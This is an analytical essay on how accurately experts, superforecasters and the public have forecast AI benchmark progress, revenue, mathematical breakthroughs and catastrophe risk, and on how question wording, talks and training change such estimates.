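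Forecasters can also predict benchmark scores from the computing power used to train a model. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fitted S-shaped curves to the relationship between the two, then tested the method by predicting the most powerful models' results from those of the other models. Overall scores on MMLU and another broad benchmark were fairly predictable. An S-shaped curve also levels off near the top, so it can't produce a forecast above 100%, such as 117%.

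A forecaster who uses this method still has to predict how much computing power companies will buy. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with assumptions that Epoch AI used in a model of future AI progress. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by about 6% to 11% a year, and experts of all kinds expected 6% to 20%. Epoch AI assumed 34% to 91%. Over ten years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by about three, while growth of 34% multiplies it by about 19. Participants who gave low figures argued, among other things, that companies could not keep raising their spending at recent rates for long. That argument is sensible for most kinds of investment, and it shows how comparing AI with them can lead to a low forecast.

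People forecasting 2025 predicted benchmark scores more accurately, though not on every benchmark. The table shows the median forecasts in Epoch AI's report. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, and a score of 1 matches human experts. SWE-bench Verified tests software repairs, Cybench tests hacking, and OSWorld tests everyday computer use.

| Benchmark | Score when people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
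|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |

While the survey was open, some scores had already risen, reaching 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified, so later respondents had better starting points. Even so, a forecast of no change would have been far too low on all five benchmarks. On Cybench, some respondents described how difficult the test was instead of extending the trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was seven points too high, so simply telling trainees to expect faster progress would have made it worse.

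These forecasters were recruited mainly through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, a site about AI, and most of them already expected rapid progress. Their results therefore can't show whether their successes came from their methods or their general outlook. They still badly underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date. About $6.4 billion would have been more accurate, and revenue grew almost fivefold from that level. Many respondents used growth rates that topped out at threefold, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the more accurate figure.

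Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reviews a mid-January 2026 forecast of how long a software task AI systems could complete half the time by the end of the year. By early March, the forecast clearly seemed too low to the person who had made it.

For questions like these, a course could teach a routine that takes a few minutes. Trainees would look up the latest score, then estimate the future score if progress stopped, continued at its past rate or accelerated. They would also check how similar benchmarks developed, and then give a range wide enough to reflect how much these estimates differ. The routine would have helped many of the forecasters who overlooked Minerva or stayed too close to an old score.

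## Repeated forecasts by AI experts, policy researchers and superforecasters since 2025

Most of the forecasts scored so far came from people who answered once or over a few months, so they are little help in tracking how anyone's views changed as AI improved. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same people questions about AI roughly once a month, and it plans to continue for at least three years. This Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes researchers at policy think tanks, one of the groups that might take a forecasting course. By spring 2026, experts and superforecasters had both raised their estimates of AI's impact. That September, AI solved a famous mathematical problem. The median expert had given an event of this kind a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

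### Members and methods

Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answered the same questions.

Each survey, or "wave", has five or six questions, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. The panel has no teams or debates, because the XPT's debates had generally failed to resolve disagreements. Waves have covered subjects including science, robotics and security. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth wave, which covered AI's possible benefits.

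The policy researchers work at places such as the Brookings Institution, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They advise officials but mostly don't make the decisions, and many of them follow AI for a living. A civil servant newly assigned to AI policy may forecast more like the public, who expected slower progress than experts on most questions.

Most people the institute approached did not join. Of the 881 policy researchers it listed as candidates, 96 took part. About 28% of the experts in the first wave had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those on the institute's original list. Giving experts with those ties less weight did not meaningfully change the overall forecasts.

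### Policy researchers and other experts

Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of professions on 68 forecasts about AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Policy researchers therefore gave much the same forecasts as computer scientists, economists and people in the industry.

The groups were too small to rule out modest differences. With 75 people in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of the Good Judgment Project's course in most years. Similar forecasts also aren't necessarily accurate, because all four professions could be making the same mistake.

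Experts' forecasts differed far more within professions than between them. A quarter of experts gave a median forecast that AI-discovered drugs would make up 10% or less of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter gave a median of 50% or more. An official who consults one economist and one computer scientist may hear two very different forecasts, but probably not because of their professions.

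Superforecasters also largely agreed with experts. The two groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases, and where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. The median superforecaster expected self-driving vehicles to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert expected 20%. Drug discovery was an exception. Superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of those sales in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

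### Revisions after nine months

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question for the first time. The question was how AI's impact on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists give each level a probability, and the institute uses these to calculate an average level. The table covers only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

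| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which cut the gap between the two groups from 0.36 levels to 0.17. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose level 7 as the most likely outcome, but by 2026 they most often chose level 8. The share of experts who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%.

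About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. With so many people moving in each direction, some may have just answered a vague question differently on a different day. The institute could check this by asking some panelists the same question twice within an uneventful week.

The institute's summary gives no reasons for the revisions. It also groups all experts together, so it doesn't show whether policy researchers revised their forecasts more or less than the others. In the first wave, people who expected a very large impact cited the speed of AI's deployment and the prospect of AI improving itself. Those who expected less cited physical and regulatory bottlenecks, and said that rapid growth tends to level off. Nine more months of rapid progress may have made the arguments for a very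 large impact more persuasive, though this is a guess.

The repeated question was about impact, although the summary's title refers to updated "timelines". The dates panelists gave for AGI are therefore a starting point for later comparisons. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

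The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. The two medians together therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though readers could easily take the date to mean a 50% chance. A short course could teach policy staff to account for this condition.

### The Millennium Prize question

In the second wave, in August and September 2025, respondents estimated the probability that AI would solve or "substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) records answers from 277 experts, including 97 researchers at policy think tanks, and from 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. It describes all these groups' forecasts as largely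 similar, so the experts' figures are a reasonable guide to each group's.

| By the end of | Lowest quarter of experts (at most) | Median expert | Highest quarter of experts (at least) | Chance implied by the past rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 9% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 47% |

The last column starts from one solution in 25 years, or 4% a year, and assumes that this rate stays constant.

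On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, which Terence Tao discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, appeared the same month.

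The answer is therefore already "yes" for all three dates in the ordinary sense of the question, but the formal terms are stricter. They require the Clay Mathematics Institute to report credibly that AI found a solution, or that the people who found it testify to substantial help from AI. The help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists judge that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. If Clay doesn't report either by the deadline, the answer is "no".

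Some panelists had pointed out in 2025 that Clay must wait at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize. The question requires only that Clay report a solution, which it could do before the award. But if Clay waited until the award to report OpenAI's solution, the earliest possible date would be September 2028. The 2027 question would then resolve as "no", although AI had solved the problem more than a year before the deadline.

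The difference greatly affects the scores. If Clay reports a solution in time, the median expert's 10% forecast for 2027 gets a poor Brier score of 0.81. If Clay waits, the same forecast gets a very good score of 0.01, even though the expert's understanding of AI would be the same in both cases.

The more optimistic experts' forecasts were closer to what AI did. Someone who gave 20% for 2027 assigned about seven times as much probability to the outcome as someone who gave 3%. However, the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results are closer to one surprise than two, since the same general advances in AI probably explain both, and even well-calibrated 10% forecasts should come true one time in ten.

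### Why the base rate gave too low an answer

The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 almost match the past rate of solutions. Many panelists with low forecasts explicitly argued from this rate, noting that only one problem had been solved in 25 years. A standard forecasting course would have encouraged panelists to start from that rate, and would probably have lowered the higher forecasts.

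The past rate described how quickly mathematicians solved these problems without modern AI, so it was a poor guide once AI could do original mathematics. The experts disagreed about whether AI was about to reach that point. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current systems seemed unable to do creative work of this kind, while others cited AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Learning to calculate a base rate would not have helped them determine which side was right.

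Panelists with high forecasts often relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems and would do so within about 18 months. Reporters later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Sceptics tended to ignore or dismiss the statement, and one cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. The optimists were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, though OpenAI published the solution first.

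Readers would be unwise to conclude that people should believe AI companies more. Panelists who distrusted company claims could point to Elon Musk's repeated promises about self-driving cars. To judge how much weight company announcements deserve, a forecaster would need to check many of them, including forgotten ones.

### Two early benchmark results

Another of the panel's forecasts proved too low even sooner. In the fourth wave (November and December 2025), the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

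Forecasters in the XPT also underestimated benchmark progress, but the test in this case was small. According to a commenter on the institute's post, it had 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. The best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A gain of a few problems can therefore look like five years of progress.

In the eighth wave, the median expert predicted that AI's time horizon at 80% success on METR's software tasks would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which nearly matched both medians.

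Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did, and gave a slightly earlier date for AGI. So officials can't assume that superforecasters will always be more cautious than experts about AI, though they mostly were in the XPT.

The institute doesn't appear to have published an accuracy report on the whole panel yet. It intends to identify the most accurate members and see what they believe about the longer term, and it expects much better evidence as questions resolve in 2027 and 2030. Until then, the Millennium Prize and programming results are striking examples but not a fair sample, because forecasts that came out about right attract less attention.

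### Disputes over what panelists said

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal objected to how the institute reported one result from the first wave. Panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", but the institute presented their answers as the probability of rapid progress.

The probability a panelist gives a scenario can be very different from the share of panelists they expect to choose it. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous either way. The most likely share of panelists choosing "rapid" is then 0%, although the average of the possible shares is 30%. Someone who expects the panel to split evenly might answer 50% even if they thought rapid progress unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, and a commenter noted the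 same correction on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The institute maintained that its main findings were unaffected, but titotal recommended asking for the probability directly in future.

A second dispute concerned superforecasters. In February 2026 the institute called them "the most bullish group" on AI's progress at forecasting, because their median date for AI to beat them on the ForecastBench benchmark was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary had left out an important qualification from the full report. Many respondents who expected an early AI win thought it would mean little, partly because developers could enter many systems and many questions concerned weather, sport or financial data.

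The complaint is partly fair, because "bullish" implies a confidence in AI's judgment that many superforecasters had not expressed. But they did give the earliest date, and the summary mentioned disagreement about its significance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in how they compare with AI. In a later post, *Not So Fast*, the company reports that the institute has promised a new round with superforecasters in the fall, and argues that this might only postpone the problem of comparing AI with an old human score.

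### A starting point for estimates of catastrophe

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included forecasts of catastrophe, defined almost exactly as in the XPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's estimate depended heavily on the pace of AI progress up to 2030.

| AI-related catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
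|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the XPT, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without assuming rapid progress. The new panel's experts seem less worried, even though they have seen four more years of progress. Recruitment is a likely reason, because the XPT attracted people willing to spend months discussing extinction, whereas the panel was meant to represent the experts policymakers would consult. Asking about slow and rapid progress separately may also have affected the answers.

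The same wave included a question about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups gave it an even chance of happening by 2035, if it happened at all. Such a question could be used to test forecasts of harm within a decade.

### Learning from events and learning from a course

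Asking the same question repeatedly can show whether people learn from events consistently. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise an estimate. One upward revision is consistent with good forecasting, but if panelists raised their estimates of AI's impact in every wave for three years, their earlier estimates would probably have been too low for reasons they could have noticed. This check works even for the question about AI's impact in 2040, which the institute says it will never resolve.

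A second check is whether panelists revise their catastrophe forecasts as they said they would. If the evidence increasingly points to rapid AI progress, experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress should move their overall estimates towards 10%. This is worth checking because people's answers to such "what if" questions were unstable in the 2023 debate between skeptics and concerned experts.

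Neither check can measure the effect of training. Everyone on the panel lives through the same events, and members can compare their forecasts with other people's once the institute publishes the results. Superforecasters may have changed their forecasts more in 2026 because they are better at revising their beliefs, because their earlier forecasts were lower, or because they had seen the experts' answers.

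The institute also plans to show panelists their own accuracy and see whether their later forecasts improve. If everyone gets this feedback at once, any improvement could come from easier questions or from practice. The institute could rule out these explanations by giving feedback to a randomly chosen half of the panel first, and it could test an hour of forecasting training the same way. It has already experimented with the default answers and the order of options in its surveys.

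If the 277 experts from the second wave were split into two equal groups, such a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 0.34 standard deviations, a little over half the improvement from the Good Judgment Project's course in its best year. With only the 97 policy researchers, the smallest improvement it would have the same chance of detecting is about 0.57 standard deviations, close to the course's best result. The trial would also need to run for many waves, because each has only five or six questions and some of them won't resolve until 2040.

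## How a single event or a change of wording moves AI-risk estimates

The LEAP panel's members revised their views over nine months of news. People can also change an estimate of AI risk within an hour, after hearing a talk, or within minutes, when asked for the same number in a different format. A training session can move an estimate, make it consistent with the person's other estimates, or make it more accurate. Of these effects, the Good Judgment Project measured only the gain in accuracy, which nobody can yet measure for an AI catastrophe.

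### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better able to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

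About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 afterwards. The study compares the answers of the 89 who did both. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%.

The median answer moved up one band, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoints. That makes the change look bigger than it was. Fifty-four of the 89 people chose the same band both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. With bands this wide, the median can only change in steps of 20 points, and it can change when only a few people move from below 60% to above it.

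| How much people had heard before | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing.) The fall among experts comes from two people, so it means little, but newcomers clearly changed their estimates more than well-read people did. An official new to AI policy would probably be easier to sway than an AI researcher, whether or not the change was an improvement.

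Before the talk, people's familiarity with the subject had no significant correlation with their estimates. Afterwards, those less familiar with it tended to give higher estimates. If the talk had mainly taught newcomers what well-read people already knew, the two groups should have ended up with similar estimates, but the newcomers' were higher. The well-read may have been resistant to changing their minds, or they may have already heard good replies to Soares that an hour-long event had no time to cover. People rated their own familiarity, and did so only after the event, when the talk might have changed how much they thought they had known.

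People also felt surer of their estimates afterwards, and newcomers' confidence rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. I don't think it is good evidence of that, because a persuasive talk would make people feel surer whether its conclusion was right or wrong.

The audience was also far from typical. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, although that survey did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from social pressure or from answering the same question twice. A better study would randomly assign half the audience to hear a skeptic for the same length of time. If each half moved towards its own speaker's view, at most one half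 could have moved closer to the truth.

### Two percent or one in 30 million

The XPT's organizers produced a much larger shift in a survey of the public, without presenting any arguments about AI. According to Williams, the respondents were college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. When several hundred of them answered in percentages, their median estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this result made him wonder whether the organizers had learned anything by asking the specialists.

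The organizers then asked the same people again, giving them eight or ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. This time people answered in the form "1 in X".

| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
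| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million chance to about 270. An official who put these figures into a cost-benefit analysis would treat AI extinction as an emergency under the first estimate and ignore it under the second.

The survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results suspected that the format did, since people usually see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another commenter proposed separating the two effects by pairing percentages with rare examples and odds with common ones, such as the roll of a die.

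Persoskie and Downs (2015) had already run related experiments on more ordinary hazards, in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*. People gave very different estimates depending on whether they answered as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000". Seeing comparison risks did not shrink that difference, but it did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events. The answer format and the comparisons therefore probably both affected the XPT result, although the earlier experiments don't show how much each contributed.

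The lower figures are not necessarily better. When the institute removed the rarest examples from its list, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger points out that they might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, an answer of "1 in 30 million" reflects the options on the list more than the risk from AI.

Percentages can mislead in the other direction. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey in which the US public's median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was also around 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. Some people seem to use a number like 15% to mean "probably not", and it would be a mistake to base policy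 on such a number.

By September 2024 the institute had not tested the odds format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. A format that cut the experts' estimates by a factor of eight and left the superforecasters' unchanged would close the gap between the two groups' AI extinction estimates in the XPT without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

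A trainer could therefore push the same estimate up or down. Friedman's advice to be less certain would raise an estimate of 1 in 30 million, while a list of rare events would lower an estimate of 2%. Both lessons sound sensible, and a trainer could not point to an outcome that proved either lesson wrong.

Researchers can at least test such lessons on rare events with known frequencies. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US will die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The answer is about 1 in 50,000. The comparison improved the guess by raising it, so comparisons don't always lower people's estimates. But a single guess is weak evidence, and Karger said he did not know whether examples would help on average.

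Karger also described a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on which formats produce the most accurate low-probability forecasts. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats work better than others, though Karger was unsure the results would hold up. He hopes to start with questions that have good base rates, such as deaths by lightning this year, then move to harder ones, such as deaths by lightning in 50 years, and finally to questions with no base rate. The last step is doubtful because someone who has learned to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million has a better feel for numbers but still has to decide which probability applies to AI.

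### What coherence checks can find

Some errors can be detected without knowing the outcome. For example, a person who answers the same question with 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another has contradicted themselves. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's plan to test whether top forecasters can judge tiny probabilities without such contradictions. Looking for contradictions tests only coherence, meaning whether a person's probabilities could all be right together. The plan also includes tests of accuracy in simulated worlds.

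The simplest checks compare a risk with a broader risk that includes it. Extinction caused by AI is one kind of extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from all causes combined. Suppose an official gives the first answers in this table and then tries to correct them.

| Chance by 2100 | First answers | Repair by raising the total | Repair by lowering the AI risk | Repair by lowering both |
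|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 2% | 4% | 2% | 0.004% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 3% | 1% | 0.003% |
| Coherent? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three repairs pass the check, although the highest estimate of AI risk is a thousand times the lowest. The official can therefore use the check to detect an error, but not to choose among the repairs.

Coherence brings a small guaranteed gain in accuracy. If the official replaced both of the first answers with 2.5%, the average Brier score for the two questions would improve whatever the outcome.

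| What happens by 2100 | Score for 2% and 3% | Score for 2.5% and 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No extinction | 0.000650 | 0.000625 |
| AI causes extinction | 0.950650 | 0.950625 |
| Something else causes extinction | 0.480650 | 0.475625 |

If humanity does not go extinct, the score improves by 0.000025. The Good Judgment Project's course improved scores by hundreds of times that amount. Giving 2.5% for both extinction from AI and extinction from any cause also implies that nothing except AI could cause extinction. The official presumably doesn't believe that, so a careful person would revise the answers further.

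Other checks can catch answers that are possible but odd. A reader of the institute's plan suggested telling people what their estimates imply. For example, someone who gives a 1% risk of extinction from biology and a 0.8% risk from natural pandemics implies that 80% of the biological risk is natural. Similarly, an official who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and a 3% chance of extinction from AI, implies that 30% of such catastrophes would end in extinction.

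That may be higher than the official meant. The XPT's threshold of fewer than 5,000 survivors would require about 99.99994% of people to die. Another reader suspected that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 80 million and 800,000 people alive. An official who notices this has good reason to lower the estimate, because the first answer was to a different question. This correction takes minutes, and it seems to me the most useful thing a short course could do for estimates of extinction.

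Coherence alone can't determine how high an estimate of AI risk should be, and comparison classes still leave a wide range. Freitas Groff (2023) found in *AI Reference Classes* that different ways of using them put the chance of extinction caused by AGI by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Thinking about a remote risk may distort people's estimates of it. Morris notes that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but give them too much weight once someone asks them to consider the possibility. An hour discussing AI extinction could raise trainees' estimates for that reason alone.

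### Asking for the evidence on each side

A single probability also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

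Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three. You know that one side has a star, so a star should come up on at least 1/6 of rolls, which Lohn calls "belief". The three unseen sides could also have stars, so a star could come up on as many as 4/6 of rolls, which Lohn calls "plausibility". Going by the sides you have seen, you might put the probability at 1/3.

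For an AI catastrophe, an expert divides 100% between certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C

plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert who admits no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
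| Expert who admits almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Two experts would both answer "25%" to the usual question even if one had much more evidence than the other. An official should want to know how much evidence is behind the answer, since further research could easily overturn an estimate based on almost none.

Lohn also shows that the two sides in the 2023 debate could mathematically have held the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, even though the probabilities they gave differed by a factor of 250. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they didn't know. But nobody asked them whether this was the case, and Lohn accepts that their arguments suggest they also disagreed about the evidence for it.

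The probability formula implicitly assumes that what the expert doesn't know would resemble what the expert does know. Someone could just as reasonably split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe. That would raise the probability of a star from 33% to 42%, and the nearly ignorant expert's probability from 25% to 50%.

Combining several experts' estimates creates further problems. Lohn gives an example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and shows how much the combined estimate depends on the remaining 85% and 80%.

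| Treatment of the remainder | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe, with conflict between the experts counted as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe, with the conflict removed and the rest scaled up (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The 32% comes from 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), which assumes that the experts' evidence is independent. By the same arithmetic, ten experts who each assigned 20% to belief and 80% to ignorance would produce a combined belief of 89%. That result would be absurd if all ten had read the same book. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have assessed the same evidence. It gives about 17% for the original two experts if neither assigns anything to ignorance. Lohn calls the variety of methods and results an important shortcoming.

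Lohn also does not promise that the proposal would improve forecasts. He writes that "accuracy is not the primary reason to move away from probability" and hopes mainly for clearer thinking and communication. Belief and plausibility would also be hard to score, because an expert who gives a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% has given an answer compatible with almost any outcome. A plausibility near 100% may also alarm an official even when it reflects only ignorance.

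The two questions are still worth asking, and officials can ask them without the mathematics. They make an expert look for reasons on both sides, which might counteract the readiness Friedman found among officials to believe a statement. Asking them would also have made the Harvard results easier to interpret. The survey there recorded only the new number, so it is unclear whether newcomers raised their estimates because Soares gave them evidence for extinction or because the talk weakened their reasons for expecting people to stay in control.

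## Forecasting courses and AI forecasting assistants for policy staff and researchers

Policy staff and AI researchers who want to estimate probabilities more accurately can take a course, practise with a calibration game or ask an AI system. Organizations that offer courses have published little about whether their students become more accurate. AI systems now have impressive forecasting records, but only on questions that resolve soon.

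### Courses, mentors and calibration games

RAND, a US policy research institute, ran a public forecasting platform and trained its own analysts to forecast on it. RAND (2024) reports that the training included seminars, videos and mentoring, and that six of the platform's strongest forecasters joined as mentors. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, two analysts who did well in an internal tournament recall that the training covered the platform, its scoring and the basics of forecasting. Joseph Matveyenko wanted more help with questions that had several possible answers, because much of the training dealt with yes/no questions. Chris Adams said that questions about extremely unlikely events often have little practical value, and he preferred to forecast trends, such as how many drones Americans would register. His approach is sensible for a tournament, but it would exclude most questions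 about AI catastrophe.

The programme has since closed. RAND's archive lists 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people and preserves the accuracy rankings, but RAND does not appear to have compared trained analysts with similar untrained ones. Its 50 "Pro Forecasters" consistently beat the crowd in 2024, as expected, since RAND had picked them for their track records. RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* describes one of them, Lennart Heim, who studied the computing power behind advanced AI and had attended a calibration workshop. Heim is the kind of researcher these courses are meant for, but we can't tell from one person's success how much was due to the workshop rather than to talent and knowledge of the subject.

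Open Philanthropy commissioned a calibration game for its staff, who have to estimate things like the chance that a grant will succeed, and then released it to the public. Players rate their confidence in their answers to factual questions and can answer hundreds in a few hours. The foundation doesn't seem to have published a test of whether the game improves players' forecasts.

An older test of calibration training did use forecasts about technology. In 1997 Douglas Hubbard, whose firm sells the course that Kelly and Mandel later studied, trained 16 analysts at an IT research company. They judged 20 predictions about their industry, such as whether Intel would release a 300-megahertz Pentium chip by June. Hubbard reports that the analysts' confidence closely matched how often they were right, while 16 of the company's clients, who had no training, were very overconfident. But Hubbard didn't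 assign people to the two groups at random, and full-time analysts may have been better calibrated than their clients before the training.

Anyone can buy Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Fundamentals*, a self-paced online course that most people finish in 90 minutes. The company designed it mainly for professional forecasters who are new to superforecasters' methods. The best evidence that it works is probably the Good Judgment Project's experiment with its own course, though there are doubts about that experiment.

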